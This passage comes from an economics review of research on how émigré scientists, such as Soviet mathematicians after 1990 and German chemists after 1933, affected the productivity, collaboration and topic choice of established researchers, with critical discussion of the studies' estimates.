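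Among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, exposed mathematicians lost more where more émigrés had arrived. Among all 26 countries, the relationship was much weaker and barely distinguishable from zero. Losses were also larger in countries that shared more journals with others, but only when overlap was measured by the correlation or the index of intensity. With the index of similarity, the result was too uncertain to rely on.

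Borjas and Doran note that the two kinds of competition together explain about 80 percent of the variation among the ten largest countries. A close fit is not very surprising with ten countries and two explanations. The calculation also gives more weight to countries with more precise estimates, so the United States counts about 17 times as much as China.

The argument fits some countries better than others. Israel received by far the largest influx relative to its size, yet its exposed mathematicians did not clearly lose. Exposed mathematicians in India and the Netherlands lost about as much as Americans did, though there were hardly any émigrés nearby. Competition in journals could explain that, as could a worldwide change unrelated to the Soviets. Exposed mathematicians in Spain gained, so the index of similarity does not automatically produce a loss. This makes it less likely that the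 American result only reflects productive people falling back towards the average.

### Other possible explanations

The Soviet collapse that released the émigrés also ended the Cold War. If governments had paid for Soviet-style mathematics mainly because of the rivalry, funding for those fields could have fallen at the same time, and exposed Americans would have published less even if no émigré had come. In their study of topic choice, Borjas and Doran reply that mathematicians rarely rely on grants. They also looked for a shift in funding between fields and found no evidence of one.

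Borjas and Doran's third reply is statistical, and it does not work. In their 2012 article, they split each person's yearly papers into a separate count for every field, and most of these counts were zero. They then added an effect for each field in each year, which was meant to absorb any trend that affected a whole field. After they scaled up the loss from overlap by the number of fields, it was almost the same as before, and they concluded that trends within fields could not explain it.

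The estimate for papers could not have changed. The new data set has 51,467,520 observations, 64 times the original 804,180, so every mathematician appears in every field in every year. A person's overlap is the same in all 64 entries. The added effects account only for differences between fields, so they cannot explain differences between people. The new estimate for the index of similarity is −0.0238, which multiplied by 64 gives the original −1.523.

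Suppose, for example, that funding for differential equations had collapsed and specialists in the subject had written half as many papers. The added effect would capture only the average fall in such papers across all American mathematicians, most of whom never wrote on differential equations. The specialists' much larger loss would still look like an effect of Soviet competition. A proper check would compare people with the same specialty, but their overlap would be similar, leaving little to compare.

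A shift in funding therefore remains possible, though nobody has documented one. A funding explanation would also have to account for losses abroad. Cuts in American budgets would not have reduced the output of exposed mathematicians in India, and most of the drift away from Soviet-style topics happened outside the United States as well as inside it.

Changes in collaboration are a less likely explanation for the loss. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, treat the Soviet collapse as a sudden release of hidden knowledge and test whether researchers need larger teams when there is more to know. They found that teams grew more afterwards in the subfields where Soviet mathematics was strong than in those where it was weak. Larger teams should have raised the output that Borjas and Doran measured for exposed Americans,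 because they give every co-author full credit for a joint paper, but they still found a loss.

Some critics distrust Borjas's immigration research in general. Smith (2026), in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Cite George Borjas*, collects errors that other economists and sociologists have reported in two of his recent papers. One, on the wages of skilled foreign workers, compared wages from different years. The other, on whether researchers' politics affect their results, left out four teams because of a coding error. Smith does not discuss the mathematicians, and neither error bears directly on Borjas's work on them.

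### Whether American mathematics grew

Borjas and Doran conclude that the émigrés' papers roughly replaced those that Americans would otherwise have written, but this depends heavily on which of their two calculations one uses. In the calculation for 1992 to 1999, American incumbents published 607 fewer papers a year than predicted (standard error 190), while the émigrés published 371. On those figures, each émigré paper would have displaced about 1.6 American ones.

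The other calculation, which covers 1992 to 2008, gives a shortfall of 149 American papers a year, with a standard error of 167, compared with 433 papers by émigrés. The shortfall would have been zero if the émigrés' papers had all added to the total, and 433 if they had replaced American papers one for one. The estimate is within two standard errors of both figures, so the longer-run data are consistent with anything from no displacement to complete displacement.

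The larger shortfall is weak evidence for one-for-one replacement, because the method that produced it badly underestimated the output of the least exposed mathematicians. The case for crowding out depends more on individual careers, especially those of the young mathematicians who stopped publishing or changed institutions.

The total looks slightly better when measured in citations. Over the longer period, American incumbents received about 1,500 fewer citations a year than predicted and the émigrés received about 2,900, for a net gain of about 1,400. The standard error is almost 2,400, so the true gain could be zero. If the gain is real, some theorems by Americans were replaced by somewhat more useful ones. Borjas and Doran are reluctant to call even that a benefit, because a proved theorem stays true for good, and an important later result might have depended on a theorem that a displaced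 mathematician never proved.

In their review, Borjas and Doran add that the outcome might have been very different if private firms had hired the émigrés, because firms can respond to new opportunities more easily than universities can.

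## When newcomers make established researchers more productive

Some Americans gained from the same Soviet influx that crowded others out. Persi Diaconis, for example, needed Nicolai Reshetikhin's knowledge of Soviet work on a problem he was working on, and extra posts or journal pages would not have given him that knowledge.

A strong researcher can help others in at least three ways. Two people working together may solve a problem that neither could solve alone. An adviser can teach a student techniques and a sense of which problems are worth attempting. As Diaconis found, a newcomer may also know of results that others have never read, or have read without seeing their use. The contact needed ranges from a single conversation, in Diaconis's case, to years of advising for a doctoral student. To find the gains, economists therefore have to look at who worked with whom, which a comparison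 of whole fields doesn't show.

### Knowledge that arrives with people

If readers could learn everything they needed from a Soviet paper published in 1980, it would make no difference to American scientists in 1995 whether its author still lived in Moscow or had moved to Chicago. Ganguli (2015), in *Immigration and Ideas*, tested this on the Russian scientists who came to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed. Many of them worked outside mathematics. Census figures that Ganguli (2014) cites in *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge* suggest that close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers arrived in the 1990s.

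Ganguli followed American cities and scientific fields over time and found that citations to Soviet-era work rose when Russian scientists arrived. She also paired the émigrés' Soviet-era papers with comparable ones and found that the émigrés' papers gained citations relative to the others after the move. The second comparison is more telling, because the end of Soviet restrictions made both papers in a pair easier to obtain. It cannot fully establish that people used the work, since they may have cited a new colleague out of courtesy after meeting at a seminar. Émigrés may also have moved just as American interest in their subjects was growing. Still, few Americans had read the translated Soviet journals, so they plausibly needed someone to explain many of the results.

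New knowledge can also change how people work. The economist Benjamin Jones argues that as a field grows, each researcher can master a smaller share of it, so researchers specialise more and need partners who know the rest. This idea, known as the burden of knowledge, would explain why Agrawal and colleagues found larger teams after the Soviet opening. They studied theoretical mathematics papers from 1970 to 2010, excluding any with a Soviet co-author. In subfields where Soviet mathematicians were strong, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 before 1990 to 1.78 afterwards, compared with a rise from 1.26 to 1.55 in other subfields. The extra growth in the Soviet-rich subfields was about 8 percent.

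Competition for jobs could also have driven mathematicians to team up. Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked separately at journals local to Japan, where hardly any émigrés settled, and found the same pattern. Authors in the Soviet-rich subfields also became more specialised and cited more Soviet work. So Soviet ideas seem to have made co-authors more valuable even where few Soviet mathematicians came. But larger teams do not necessarily mean more research. If two mathematicians now write a paper that one would have written before, each has less time for other work.

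### Rivals and department colleagues

In *Which Peers Matter?*, Borjas and Doran studied how emigration affected the output of the 11,173 mathematicians who stayed in the former Soviet Union. The effects were very uneven. One mathematician might lose many people who worked on the same topics, another might lose department colleagues, and another a co-author. This let Borjas and Doran compare the effects of losing each kind of peer.

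They measured each loss by the share of earlier papers that the émigrés had written. Suppose émigrés had written 20 percent of the Soviet papers in one field and 8 percent in another. A mathematician who divided his own papers equally between the two fields would have a topic loss of 14 percent. The median topic loss was 11.7 percent, and even the tenth percentile was 7.3 percent. Department losses varied more. Over a fifth of the stayers were in departments that lost nobody, while a quarter were in departments where émigrés had written more than a sixth of the papers. About a fifth of the stayers lost at least one co-author.

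The émigrés were not a random selection. Between 1982 and 1991 they published 12.8 papers each on average, compared with 6.3 for the stayers. A mathematician whose co-authors all received offers from abroad was probably unusual too, so comparing stayers who lost many peers with stayers who lost few could mislead. Borjas and Doran needed what economists call an instrument, something that made people leave but did not otherwise affect the work of those who stayed.

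Borjas and Doran used Jewish identity to predict who would emigrate, because Jewish mathematicians had suffered from Soviet anti-Semitism and Israel offered them automatic citizenship. They had no list of Jewish mathematicians, so they compared surnames with those of 8,500 people in an encyclopedia of Russian Jews. Of the mathematicians with a matching surname, 17.4 percent emigrated, compared with 7.8 percent of the others. A mathematician who stayed was therefore likely to lose more peers if many of them had matching surnames, and the estimates use only the part of the losses that can be predicted from surnames.

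The surname list is a crude guide, because practically all the mathematicians who moved to Israel must have had Jewish family, but only about 30 percent had a surname on it. If the missing names are spread randomly, they make the estimates less precise but do not bias them.

The table shows how a stayer's output changed when 10 percent of their peers left. The average stayer published 0.8 papers a year before 1992, according to Borjas and Doran.

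| Peers who left | Change in papers a year | Standard error | As a share of 0.8 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People working on the same topics | +0.056 | 0.029 | +7% |
| Department colleagues | +0.043 | 0.037 | +5% |
| Co-authors, for all stayers | −0.006 | 0.017 | −1% |
| Co-authors, for the 5 percent of stayers with the best ones | −0.064 | 0.019 | −8% |

Stayers published more when people working on their topics left. The estimate in the table is borderline statistically significant, at slightly less than twice its standard error, but other versions are clearer. When Borjas and Doran divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the estimated gain was almost twice as large and about five times its standard error.

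Some of the gain may only reflect space that opened up in Russian-language journals, because the émigrés published less in them after leaving. Borjas and Doran therefore counted papers in about 40 leading international journals and found a rise of 22 percent for the same loss of rivals. The scientists who stayed had published little abroad before the collapse, so this was a rise from a very small number. But the gain remained clear when Borjas and Doran compared papers in the international journals after the collapse with papers in the three best Soviet journals before it. A likely reason for the gain is that emigration opened many research posts at once. Soviet scientists had often waited years for someone in such a post to retire.

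The gain is also only relative. The median stayer published four papers in the ten years up to 1991 and one in the next 17, when Soviet research funding was in disarray. Stayers who lost many rivals did better than the others, but posts and money were very scarce. Rivals may matter less where both are growing.

Demand for some subjects may also have changed after the collapse. Borjas and Doran tried to rule this out by adjusting for trends within fields, as they did in their American study, but the adjustment fails for the same reason. The instrument gives better protection because a change in demand would distort the result only if it favoured fields with many Jewish mathematicians, and Borjas and Doran report no high correlation between those fields and the ones popular in the West.

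The Soviet evidence on department colleagues is too imprecise to settle much, since it is consistent with anything from a loss of about 4 percent to a gain of about 15 percent. Waldinger studied physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts in Germany after 1933, and found that those who had lost eminent department colleagues did not become less productive than scientists in other departments. The result was the same when he counted only colleagues with the same specialty, such as the other theoretical physicists in a theoretical physicist's department.

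Easy long-distance communication cannot explain this, because scientists then communicated by letter. But German scientists wrote constantly to colleagues at other universities, and many of their collaborations crossed departments, so they may not have depended much on colleagues in their own departments.

A result of zero could also occur if a gain in open posts offset a loss of ideas. That is less likely in Germany than in the Soviet Union, because many German posts stayed empty for years. According to *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010), the German states didn't want to pay a dismissed professor's pension and a successor's salary at the same time. German science may still have suffered, since a comparison between departments misses any harm that reached all of them.

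### Working with the best

On average, losing a co-author to emigration made no measurable difference to a Soviet mathematician's output. Borjas and Doran then ranked the mathematicians who stayed by the quality of their co-authors, judged by the co-authors' lifetime output. The top 5 percent published 0.06 fewer papers a year for every 10 percent of their co-authors who emigrated, a drop equal to 8 percent of the average stayer's output. Their own output probably fell by less than 8 percent, because mathematicians with such strong co-authors probably published more than the average stayer.

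Some of this loss is unsurprising, since a partnership that ends produces no more joint papers. To test whether that explained all of it, Borjas and Doran left out all papers written with future émigrés. Mathematicians who replaced the joint work with other projects should have published more by this count, but those left behind still published 0.04 fewer papers a year for every 10% of their co-authors who left. Borjas and Doran suggest that these mathematicians lost the casual conversations in which collaborators try out ideas.

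American medical research shows a similar loss from a cause unrelated to politics. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) starts with 10,349 elite life scientists, chosen for their grants, citations, patents, prizes and similar honours. Of these, 248 had died between 1979 and 2003 while still active and no older than 67. The study focuses on the 112 stars who died suddenly, because nobody could have prepared for their loss. They had 5,267 co-authors on the faculties of American medical schools. Azoulay and colleagues matched nearly all of these co-authors with a researcher of similar age and past output who had written with a star who was still alive.

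After a star's death, the co-authors' output fell by about 8 percent compared with their counterparts. This measure of output gives more weight to papers in more-cited journals. Their papers written without the star fell by about 5 percent. The fall became clear only after three or four years and showed no sign of recovery, which makes grief an unlikely explanation. Unfinished joint projects can't explain much of it either, because the typical co-author had written only one paper with the star, and on average nine years had passed since their last joint paper.

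Stars can also help their co-authors get funding, so the co-authors might have lost access to money rather than ideas. If so, the losses should have been largest where the star had influence over grants. Azoulay and colleagues looked at stars who had sat on review panels at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and at stars with co-authors on the panels. The losses were no larger in either case. They were also not clearly larger when the star had brought in an unusually large amount of grant money. They did seem larger when the star's work was heavily cited, although the evidence for that difference is weak. Azoulay and colleagues could not test whether the stars had influenced journal editors, so lost access may still account for some of the loss.

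In a 2009 version of his German study, Waldinger found larger losses. Physicists who lost a co-author of average quality became about 13 percent less productive, and chemists 16.5 percent less productive. The loss was greater if the co-author was better than average. He left out mathematicians because they wrote too few joint papers. The abstract of the published article omits these co-author results, so they deserve somewhat less weight than his finding about departments.

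The German and American results also differ on old partnerships. In Germany, only scientists who had written with the dismissed person in the four years before the dismissal became less productive. In American medicine, earlier collaborators lost nearly as much productivity as recent ones. It is therefore unclear how long the benefit of a collaboration lasts after the joint work ends.

### Training

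Doctoral students depend on their own department much more than professors do. Waldinger followed 690 students who received mathematics doctorates from German universities between 1923 and 1938. Germany had 224 mathematics professors in 1933. Within two years the government had removed 41 of them, including ten of the 17 at Göttingen.

Waldinger measured a department's quality by the average citations of its professors. The 41 dismissed professors had accounted for 47 percent of citations, so quality fell sharply in some departments. In others it did not change, and in several it rose because the dismissed professors had received fewer citations than their colleagues. This variation helps separate the effect of teachers' quality from the effect of having fewer teachers.

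A standard deviation is a common measure of how much departments differ from one another. One standard deviation more in faculty quality had these effects on students:

| Outcome | Average student | Gain from better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a leading journal | 24% | 13 points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 10 points |
| Received any citations | 30% | 16 points |
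| Lifetime citations | 11 | 6.3 |

Each gain is a little more than half the average. In another summary of this research, Waldinger explains the contrast with professors by saying that young researchers do not yet have a professional network outside their university.

Some of this may not have been a gain for mathematics. Famous professors also wrote letters of recommendation, and a student who won a professorship with the help of such a letter kept someone else from getting it. The effect on citations is better evidence that the students did more useful work, although an adviser's reputation can also attract readers.

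### When a shared topic helps

Borjas and Doran argue that the studies conflict because they examined different kinds of relationships. People who merely work on the same topic are mostly rivals, while people who work together can gain a great deal if one of them is outstanding. This explanation fits most of the evidence, but the American medical study complicates it because a shared topic made the losses worse in that study.

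The coefficients in Azoulay and colleagues' table imply that the quarter of co-authors closest to the star in topic lost about 17 percent of their output, while the others lost about 6.5 percent. (The paper's text gives 12.2 percent for the closest quarter, which does not match the table.) The Soviet stayers, by contrast, gained when people on their topics left.

The difference is probably because everyone in the medical study had written at least one paper with the star. Co-authors with the weakest ties seem to have lost nothing. They had appeared only in the middle of the author list on their joint papers, where life scientists usually put the people who had the least to do with one another. Sharing a topic thus seems to make a collaborator more useful but a stranger more of a competitor. An AI system working on a researcher's own topic might be a useful collaborator or a competitor.

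Competition also affects more people than collaboration does. When the Soviet mathematicians left, nearly every mathematician who stayed lost some rivals, but only about a fifth lost a co-author, and the loss made little difference to most of them. An influx likewise exposes everyone in the field to competition, while only the few who work with an outstanding newcomer get the benefits of doing so. In American mathematics, fewer than 3 percent did. A few incumbents can therefore gain a lot even when the average incumbent loses.

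That share could change. In an article for a general audience, Borjas and Doran note that much scientific collaboration follows ethnic lines, and that simple measures to bring researchers together may make new partnerships much more likely. They would like people debating skilled immigration to pay more attention to what makes people collaborate.

### Whether arrivals mirror departures

Most of this evidence comes from people who lost someone, but the question here is what people gain from an influx. For rivals, the evidence from mathematics is consistent across arrivals and departures. Americans published less when Soviet specialists on their topics arrived, and mathematicians who stayed in the Soviet Union published more when such specialists left. The evidence on training is also consistent, since students in Germany did worse when good professors left, and the émigrés' American students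 published more than other students.

For co-authors, the evidence from arrivals is much weaker. Exposed Americans who wrote with émigrés produced no more highly cited papers than before. Ganguli, and Agrawal and colleagues, also studied an arrival, but their results concern citations and team size, not how much more anyone produced.

The gain from a new partner is likely to be smaller than the loss of an old one, at least at first. On average, the partnerships in the medical study had begun 11 years before the star died. By then the partners presumably knew each other's strengths, while a newcomer has to find suitable partners and may not share their language or way of working. Departures also interrupt existing work in a way that arrivals don't. A German student could lose an adviser halfway through a dissertation, and the dismissed professors, most of whom soon emigrated, could hardly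 continue to supervise from abroad.

But the measured loss could also be smaller than the star's full contribution, because people keep what they have already learned from a colleague who leaves and look for replacements. The first reason may explain why the losses in medicine took years to appear. The stars' closest collaborators wrote about 6 percent more papers without the star than before, although this estimate is very uncertain. Azoulay and colleagues point out that they could not observe what the field had gained while the star was alive and could think of no experiment that would show it. They add that when the group of researchers around a dead star shrinks, another may slowly grow in its place. If so, an arriving star could hold back some groups while helping others.

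Competition is also asymmetrical. Arrivals should hurt established researchers less than departures help them, because a professor who emigrates frees a post, while one who arrives competes mainly for vacancies.

Finally, even an outstanding scientist can work with only a limited number of people. The stars in the medical study averaged 47 co-authors over their careers.

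## How arrivals change the topics people work on

Most researchers in a field never work with a newcomer, but they can still respond to an influx by changing what they study. Some may leave a topic that has become crowded, and others may take up one that the newcomers have made more promising. Students can respond most easily because they have not yet specialised.

Researchers' choices of topic provide evidence that counts of papers do not. Borjas and Doran compare these choices to votes. Researchers who move towards the newcomers' topics presumably expect spillovers to outweigh competition, and those who move away expect the opposite. American mathematicians moved away from the Soviet émigrés' topics after 1990, whereas American inventors moved into the émigré chemists' fields after 1933. How people would respond to AI systems that are good at certain topics depends on why these two cases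 differ.

### Mathematicians who left Soviet topics

Changing fields is costly. A mathematician has to learn new techniques, find new collaborators and perhaps move to another institution. Suppose that before the influx a mathematician could produce research worth *P*ₛ on Soviet-style topics and *P*ₐ on American-style ones, and chose the Soviet-style topics because *P*ₛ was larger. If the influx changes the value of the Soviet-style work by γ, and switching costs *C*, the mathematician will switch only if:

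*P*ₛ + γ < *P*ₐ − *C*

With *P*ₛ = 10, *P*ₐ = 9 and *C* = 2, switching yields 7, so it is worthwhile only if the influx lowers the value of the Soviet-style work by more than 3. That threshold is the cost of retraining, 2, plus the mathematician's advantage in the old field, 1. Someone who loses only 2 will stay. Borjas and Doran therefore argue that if many people switched, competition must have been much stronger than spillovers.

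To see who switched topics, Borjas and Doran used 711,497 papers that 78,684 American mathematicians published between 1940 and 2009, each of which the American Mathematical Society had assigned to one of 73 fields. They counted the ten fields with the most Soviet papers in the late 1980s as Soviet-style and the other 63 as American-style. They grouped the incumbents by the topic of their first paper, which most of them probably took from their dissertation.

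In the 1980s, incumbents who had started on Soviet-style topics wrote 30 to 35 percent of their later papers in American-style fields. This share rose quickly after the influx of émigrés and reached about 50 percent in 2005. Incumbents who had started on American-style topics wrote about 20 percent of their later papers in Soviet-style fields before the influx, and still did afterwards.

Borjas and Doran estimate that the share of papers outside the authors' original fields rose by 12 percentage points more in the Soviet-style group than in the American-style group, after adjusting for experience and lasting differences between people. The chance that a paper was its author's first outside the original group of fields also rose by 13 points more in the Soviet-style group. The second result is better evidence of crowding out, because people who already worked in both kinds of field could easily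 change the balance between them.

The grouping is rough. For example, it counts operations research as Soviet-style, although the subject made up a larger share of American papers than of Soviet ones. But the move away from Soviet topics is also clear under other definitions, including one based on how far the Soviet share of papers exceeded the American share.

Much of this shift also happened in countries that received fewer émigrés. Outside the United States and the former Soviet Union, mathematicians who had started on Soviet-style topics shifted by 9.4 points, compared with 12.5 points for Americans in the same calculation. Weighted by their past output, the émigrés increased the number of mathematicians by 3.4 percent in the United States and 2.0 percent elsewhere. Borjas and Doran attribute the extra 3.1-point shift among Americans to this difference of 1.4 percentage points. On that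 basis, each 1 percent increase in mathematicians caused a shift of 2.2 points, and the influx explains 7.5 of the 12.5 points in the United States.

The other 5 points would then reflect a worldwide drift away from Soviet-style topics, unrelated to migration. By the same calculation, the influx accounts for only about 5 of the 13 points for first-ever moves. Both results assume that the drift was equally strong everywhere and that the United States differed only in the number of émigrés it received. The influx probably pushed Americans away from Soviet topics, but by perhaps half as much as the raw trend suggests.

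New mathematicians had no retraining to do, so even slightly worse prospects in a topic could change their choice of what to work on. The share of new American mathematicians whose first paper was on a Soviet-style topic fell from 32.0 percent before 1992 to 25.1 percent afterwards. The share had been stable before then, at 32.3 percent in 1978 and 32.7 percent in 1989, but by 2007 it was about 22 percent. Relative to the share among new mathematicians in the rest of the world, the American share fell by 5.5 percentage points.

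American mathematics as a whole changed less than these figures may suggest. Incumbents wrote 33.4 percent of their papers in Soviet-style fields before 1992 and 31.6 percent afterwards. The later figure is 29.8 percent if papers by new mathematicians are included. Many Americans left or avoided these fields, but they remained a large part of the country's research.

### Who moved, and how long it took

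Younger and less productive mathematicians seem to have moved to new topics most, although this depends on how one counts moves. Borjas and Doran assumed that anyone who had been publishing for at least ten years by 1992 had tenure. Among incumbents who had started on Soviet-style topics, the rise in first-ever moves to a new topic was 3.5 percentage points smaller for those with tenure. But tenure made no clear difference to the share of papers that people wrote outside their original fields.

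The chance of a first-ever move also rose less for mathematicians with higher past output. The estimates imply a rise of about 18 percentage points for someone without tenure who had written one paper every two years. The estimated rise shrinks to 12 points at 1.5 papers a year, a rate that only a tenth of American mathematicians exceeded, and disappears at 3.5 papers a year, which only one percent exceeded. Borjas and Doran conclude that the most prolific mathematicians stayed in the topics where the émigrés worked.

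The method may exaggerate this difference because it measures the chance of a move per paper. If two mathematicians each enter a new field after eight years, but one has written four papers by then and the other 32, the chance per paper is eight times as high for the first. When Borjas and Doran count all papers outside the original fields, even someone who writes 3.5 papers a year shifts by about 10 points.

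Mathematicians who changed fields after 1992 also went longer without publishing than those who had switched earlier. For those who had started on Soviet-style topics, the average gap between their previous paper and their first American-style one grew from 2.3 years before 1992 to 5.1 years after. For those who moved in the opposite direction, the gap grew from 2.2 to 3.4 years.

Some of the increase reflects age, because everyone in this sample had started publishing before 1992 and was well into a career by the 2000s. After adjusting for experience and lasting differences between people, Borjas and Doran find that the gap grew by 1.3 years for people leaving Soviet-style topics and by 0.5 years for those moving towards them. So the extra delay for people leaving crowded fields was closer to one year than to three.

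The delay may have been time spent retraining. Mathematics papers mostly cite work in their own field and a few closely related ones, so knowledge of one field is often of little use in another. Many people moving at once may also have crowded the fields they entered. Alternatively, someone who could no longer get papers on differential equations accepted might have published nothing for several years before deciding to try another subject. Borjas and Doran say that their natural experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities.

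Borjas and Doran infer that the best mathematicians stayed in their topics because they had more to gain from Soviet ideas than others did, and these gains offset the competition. The delay grew less for prolific mathematicians than for others, so changing topics was probably not unusually hard for them. Borjas and Doran's explanation is plausible, but they based it on who stayed and did not measure the gains.

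The moves could have been good for individuals and bad for mathematics, or the reverse, because a mathematician picking a topic has little reason to consider how much the work will help other people. Some who left Soviet-style topics may have brought useful techniques to their new fields, a benefit that Borjas and Doran mention but could not measure.

### Inventors who followed the émigré chemists

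In chemistry, American inventors began patenting more in the newcomers' fields. In the 60 patent classes where the émigré professors patented, the average number of patents by American inventors rose from 149 a year before 1933 to 287 a year afterwards. In the 106 comparison classes, it rose from 218 to 249. Neither count includes the émigrés' own patents.

These increases differ by 108 patents a year. After adjusting for the age of each class, foreign patenting and agreements between firms to pool their patents, Moser and colleagues estimate a difference of 75. That is a 31 percent increase over the comparison classes' average of 241 patents a year.

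The second estimate, 71 percent, uses the fields in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933 to predict where the émigrés would work. American patents rose by 58 a year, or 24 percent, in each of those fields on average. But those fields were only about 34 percentage points more likely than others to gain an émigré. Dividing 58 by 0.34 gives an effect of about 170 patents a year for a field that an émigré entered, which is 71 percent of the comparison average.

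This division assumes that the dismissed chemists' fields grew faster only because émigré professors worked in them. It also magnifies any error in the 58. The standard error is 58 patents, so the data are consistent with an increase of about 23 to 118 percent, which includes the simpler estimate of 31 percent.

Moser and colleagues think the estimate of 31 percent may be too low because antisemitism kept émigrés out of the most promising fields. The chemical company Du Pont, for instance, rejected the leading biochemist Carl Neuberg because he looked too Jewish. Universities accepted biochemists and physical chemists more readily than organic chemists. But the estimates may also be too high, because the effects become smaller and less certain when Moser and colleagues allow each of the dismissed chemists' fields to continue along its own earlier trend. An increase in the émigrés' fields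 is likely, but its size is uncertain.

The incumbents do not explain the change. Moser and colleagues identified 210,410 Americans who had patented in the 166 classes before 1933, most of them only once. The chance of patenting in any given year fell from 9.7 percent before 1933 to 1.5 percent afterwards among those who worked mainly in the émigrés' fields, and from 9.8 to 1.3 percent among the others. Both rates fell steeply because everyone in the group had to have a patent before 1933 but not afterwards.

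The more exposed incumbents are slightly more likely to patent than the others before adjusting for career stage, and slightly less likely after. Neither result shows a gain large enough to explain the growth of the émigrés' fields.

New entrants account for much of the increase in patenting. In the émigrés' fields, the number of people patenting in a class for the first time rose from 116 to 179 a year, while in the comparison classes it fell from 175 to 163. After adjustments, the émigrés' fields attracted 58 additional entrants per class each year, an increase of 35 percent. Three quarters of them had no earlier patent in any of the 166 classes. Moser and colleagues conclude that the émigrés increased invention overall and did not just draw inventors from other fields.

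The data don't support so strong a conclusion. The number of people with no earlier patent in any of the classes rose from 92 to 112 a year in the average émigré class, but it fell from 144 to 109 in the average comparison class. Part of the fall is artificial, because the records begin in 1920 and many experienced inventors therefore look new in the early years. But some beginners may also have entered the émigrés' fields instead of the comparison fields. Each would count as a gain in one group and a loss in the other, so the difference between the groups would be larger than any increase in total invention.

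Moser and colleagues found that experienced inventors did not switch from the comparison fields to the émigrés' fields more often after 1933. The same comparison can't be made for beginners, because they have no earlier patents that could show which field they would otherwise have worked in.

### How a few professors could have had such an effect

Only 13 of the 26 émigré professors held American patents, 157 in total. The estimated increase is 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes from 1933 to 1970, or more than 100,000 patents even after allowing for those that belong to several classes.

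The émigrés' influence spread partly through people who worked with them. Moser and colleagues found 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré. Before 1933 these co-inventors had taken out eight patents, half of them exclusively in what became the émigrés' fields. Afterwards they took out 568, 83 percent of them exclusively in those fields. Most of these patents did not involve an émigré, so the co-inventors continued the work independently. Another 154 people shared a patent with one of the co-inventors and took out 1,529 patents after 1933, also mostly in the émigrés' fields.

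The jump from eight patents to 568 exaggerates the émigrés' influence, because anyone who patented with an émigré after 1933 was by definition active then, and many had probably just begun their careers. Even if the émigrés had caused every patent by both groups, this would explain only about 2 percent of the estimated increase. Most of the increase must have come from the émigrés' influence on people who never shared a patent with them, such as students, colleagues and readers, or from causes unrelated to the émigrés.

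One possibility is that the 31 percent increase may have been the effect of a much larger group of refugees, not the professors alone. Moser and colleagues found 34 younger chemists who left for the United States before becoming professors. They took out 169 patents after 1933, two thirds of them exclusively in the professors' fields. By 1944, the German Jewish refugees in the country included about 2,400 academics from all subjects. The professors' patents may therefore show which fields this larger group worked in.

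### Fields that lost their arrivals

If new arrivals bring others into a field, stopping the arrivals should reduce work in it, and the American immigration quotas of the 1920s did this in fields that depended on immigrants. Moser and colleagues used the wording of scientific publications to divide the physical sciences into 646 fields, and identified those in which scientists based in Eastern and Southern Europe had been prominent. After 1924, scientists in the United States took out 30 percent fewer patents in these fields relative to other fields. The decline became visible in the 1930s and lasted through the 1950s.

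The missing immigrants' own patents account for little of the decline. Moser and colleagues estimate that 568 physical scientists stayed away and that they would have taken out 1,331 patents between 1921 and 1950. The total shortfall was 21,674, so their patents made up only about 6 percent of it. The rest came from people who were in the country. About 18 percent fewer scientists worked in the affected fields, and those who did produced about 48 percent fewer patents each. (Together these two figures would imply a fall of 57 percent, so they are not an exact breakdown of the main estimate of 30 percent.)

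Incumbents born in the United States were among those who patented less. In the chemists' case, by contrast, incumbents did not clearly gain from the newcomers. One possible reason is that the two groups of newcomers had different roles. The quotas kept away about 670 scientists who would have come as students and only 122 who would have come as professors. Students work in incumbents' laboratories and later collaborate with them, whereas established professors may compete with them. Moser and colleagues find that patenting fell by about 26 percent among scientists with ties to colleagues born in Eastern or Southern Europe, but they do not test whether students explain the difference between the two cases.

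Canadian patents in the affected fields did not fall, which makes a general decline in these fields less likely and helps rule out the Depression, which affected both countries. The comparison would be misleading if many scientists who could not enter the United States went to Canada, because their work there could hide a decline.

### How a dominant scientist keeps others out

Outstanding researchers can also deter people from entering their fields. The earlier study of co-authors of star scientists who had died raised the possibility that a new group might grow as the star's group shrank. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) by looking at everyone who worked on the star's subjects, including people who had never worked with the star.

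Azoulay and colleagues began with 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5 percent of the profession, and studied 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. To find each star's subfields, they took the papers the star had led in the last five years of life and used an algorithm from PubMed, a database of medical research, to find other articles with similar keywords, titles and abstracts. The algorithm ignores citations and co-authorship, so a subfield can include people who worked on the same subject without any connection to the star. They compared these subfields with those of similar stars who were still alive.

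After a star died, collaborators published less in the subfield, while people who had never collaborated with the star published more. In an earlier version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues put the average increase among non-collaborators at 8.6 percent. The increase came mainly from scientists who had worked in other fields, not from the star's established competitors. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

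Azoulay and colleagues argue that the prospect of challenging a leading scientist was enough to deter these outsiders. The stars do not seem to have kept them away by controlling grants or journals. For example, a biologist from a neighbouring field might have a new approach to a problem that a star is working on. Learning the subject would take years, and the star's laboratory might solve the problem in that time. Even if it did not, readers might trust the star's approach more. The biologist may reasonably choose another problem without ever having a grant or paper rejected. Consistent with this explanation, most of the entry occurred in fields that had lost an especially accomplished star.

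The star's collaborators could still make entry difficult. Azoulay and colleagues found less entry where the collaborators held positions that gave them influence over funding or publication. Entry also appeared to be lower where the collaborators formed a close network or where the field relied on a narrow set of techniques. Azoulay and colleagues describe part of this evidence as only suggestive.

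In a summary of the earlier version, Azoulay and colleagues conclude that stars tend to keep their leading positions "a bit too long". The highly cited papers support this view but do not settle it, because the field also lost whatever the star would have discovered. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to other sciences. Most life scientists work in small, fairly separate subfields, and their teams are much larger than those in pure mathematics and much smaller than those in particle physics.

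Deterrence could help explain why young Americans avoided Soviet topics. A student who expected to compete with several outstanding specialists in differential equations had a reason to choose another subject, even if jobs had been plentiful. For the same reason, researchers might avoid topics on which AI systems did very well.

### Why mathematics and chemistry differ

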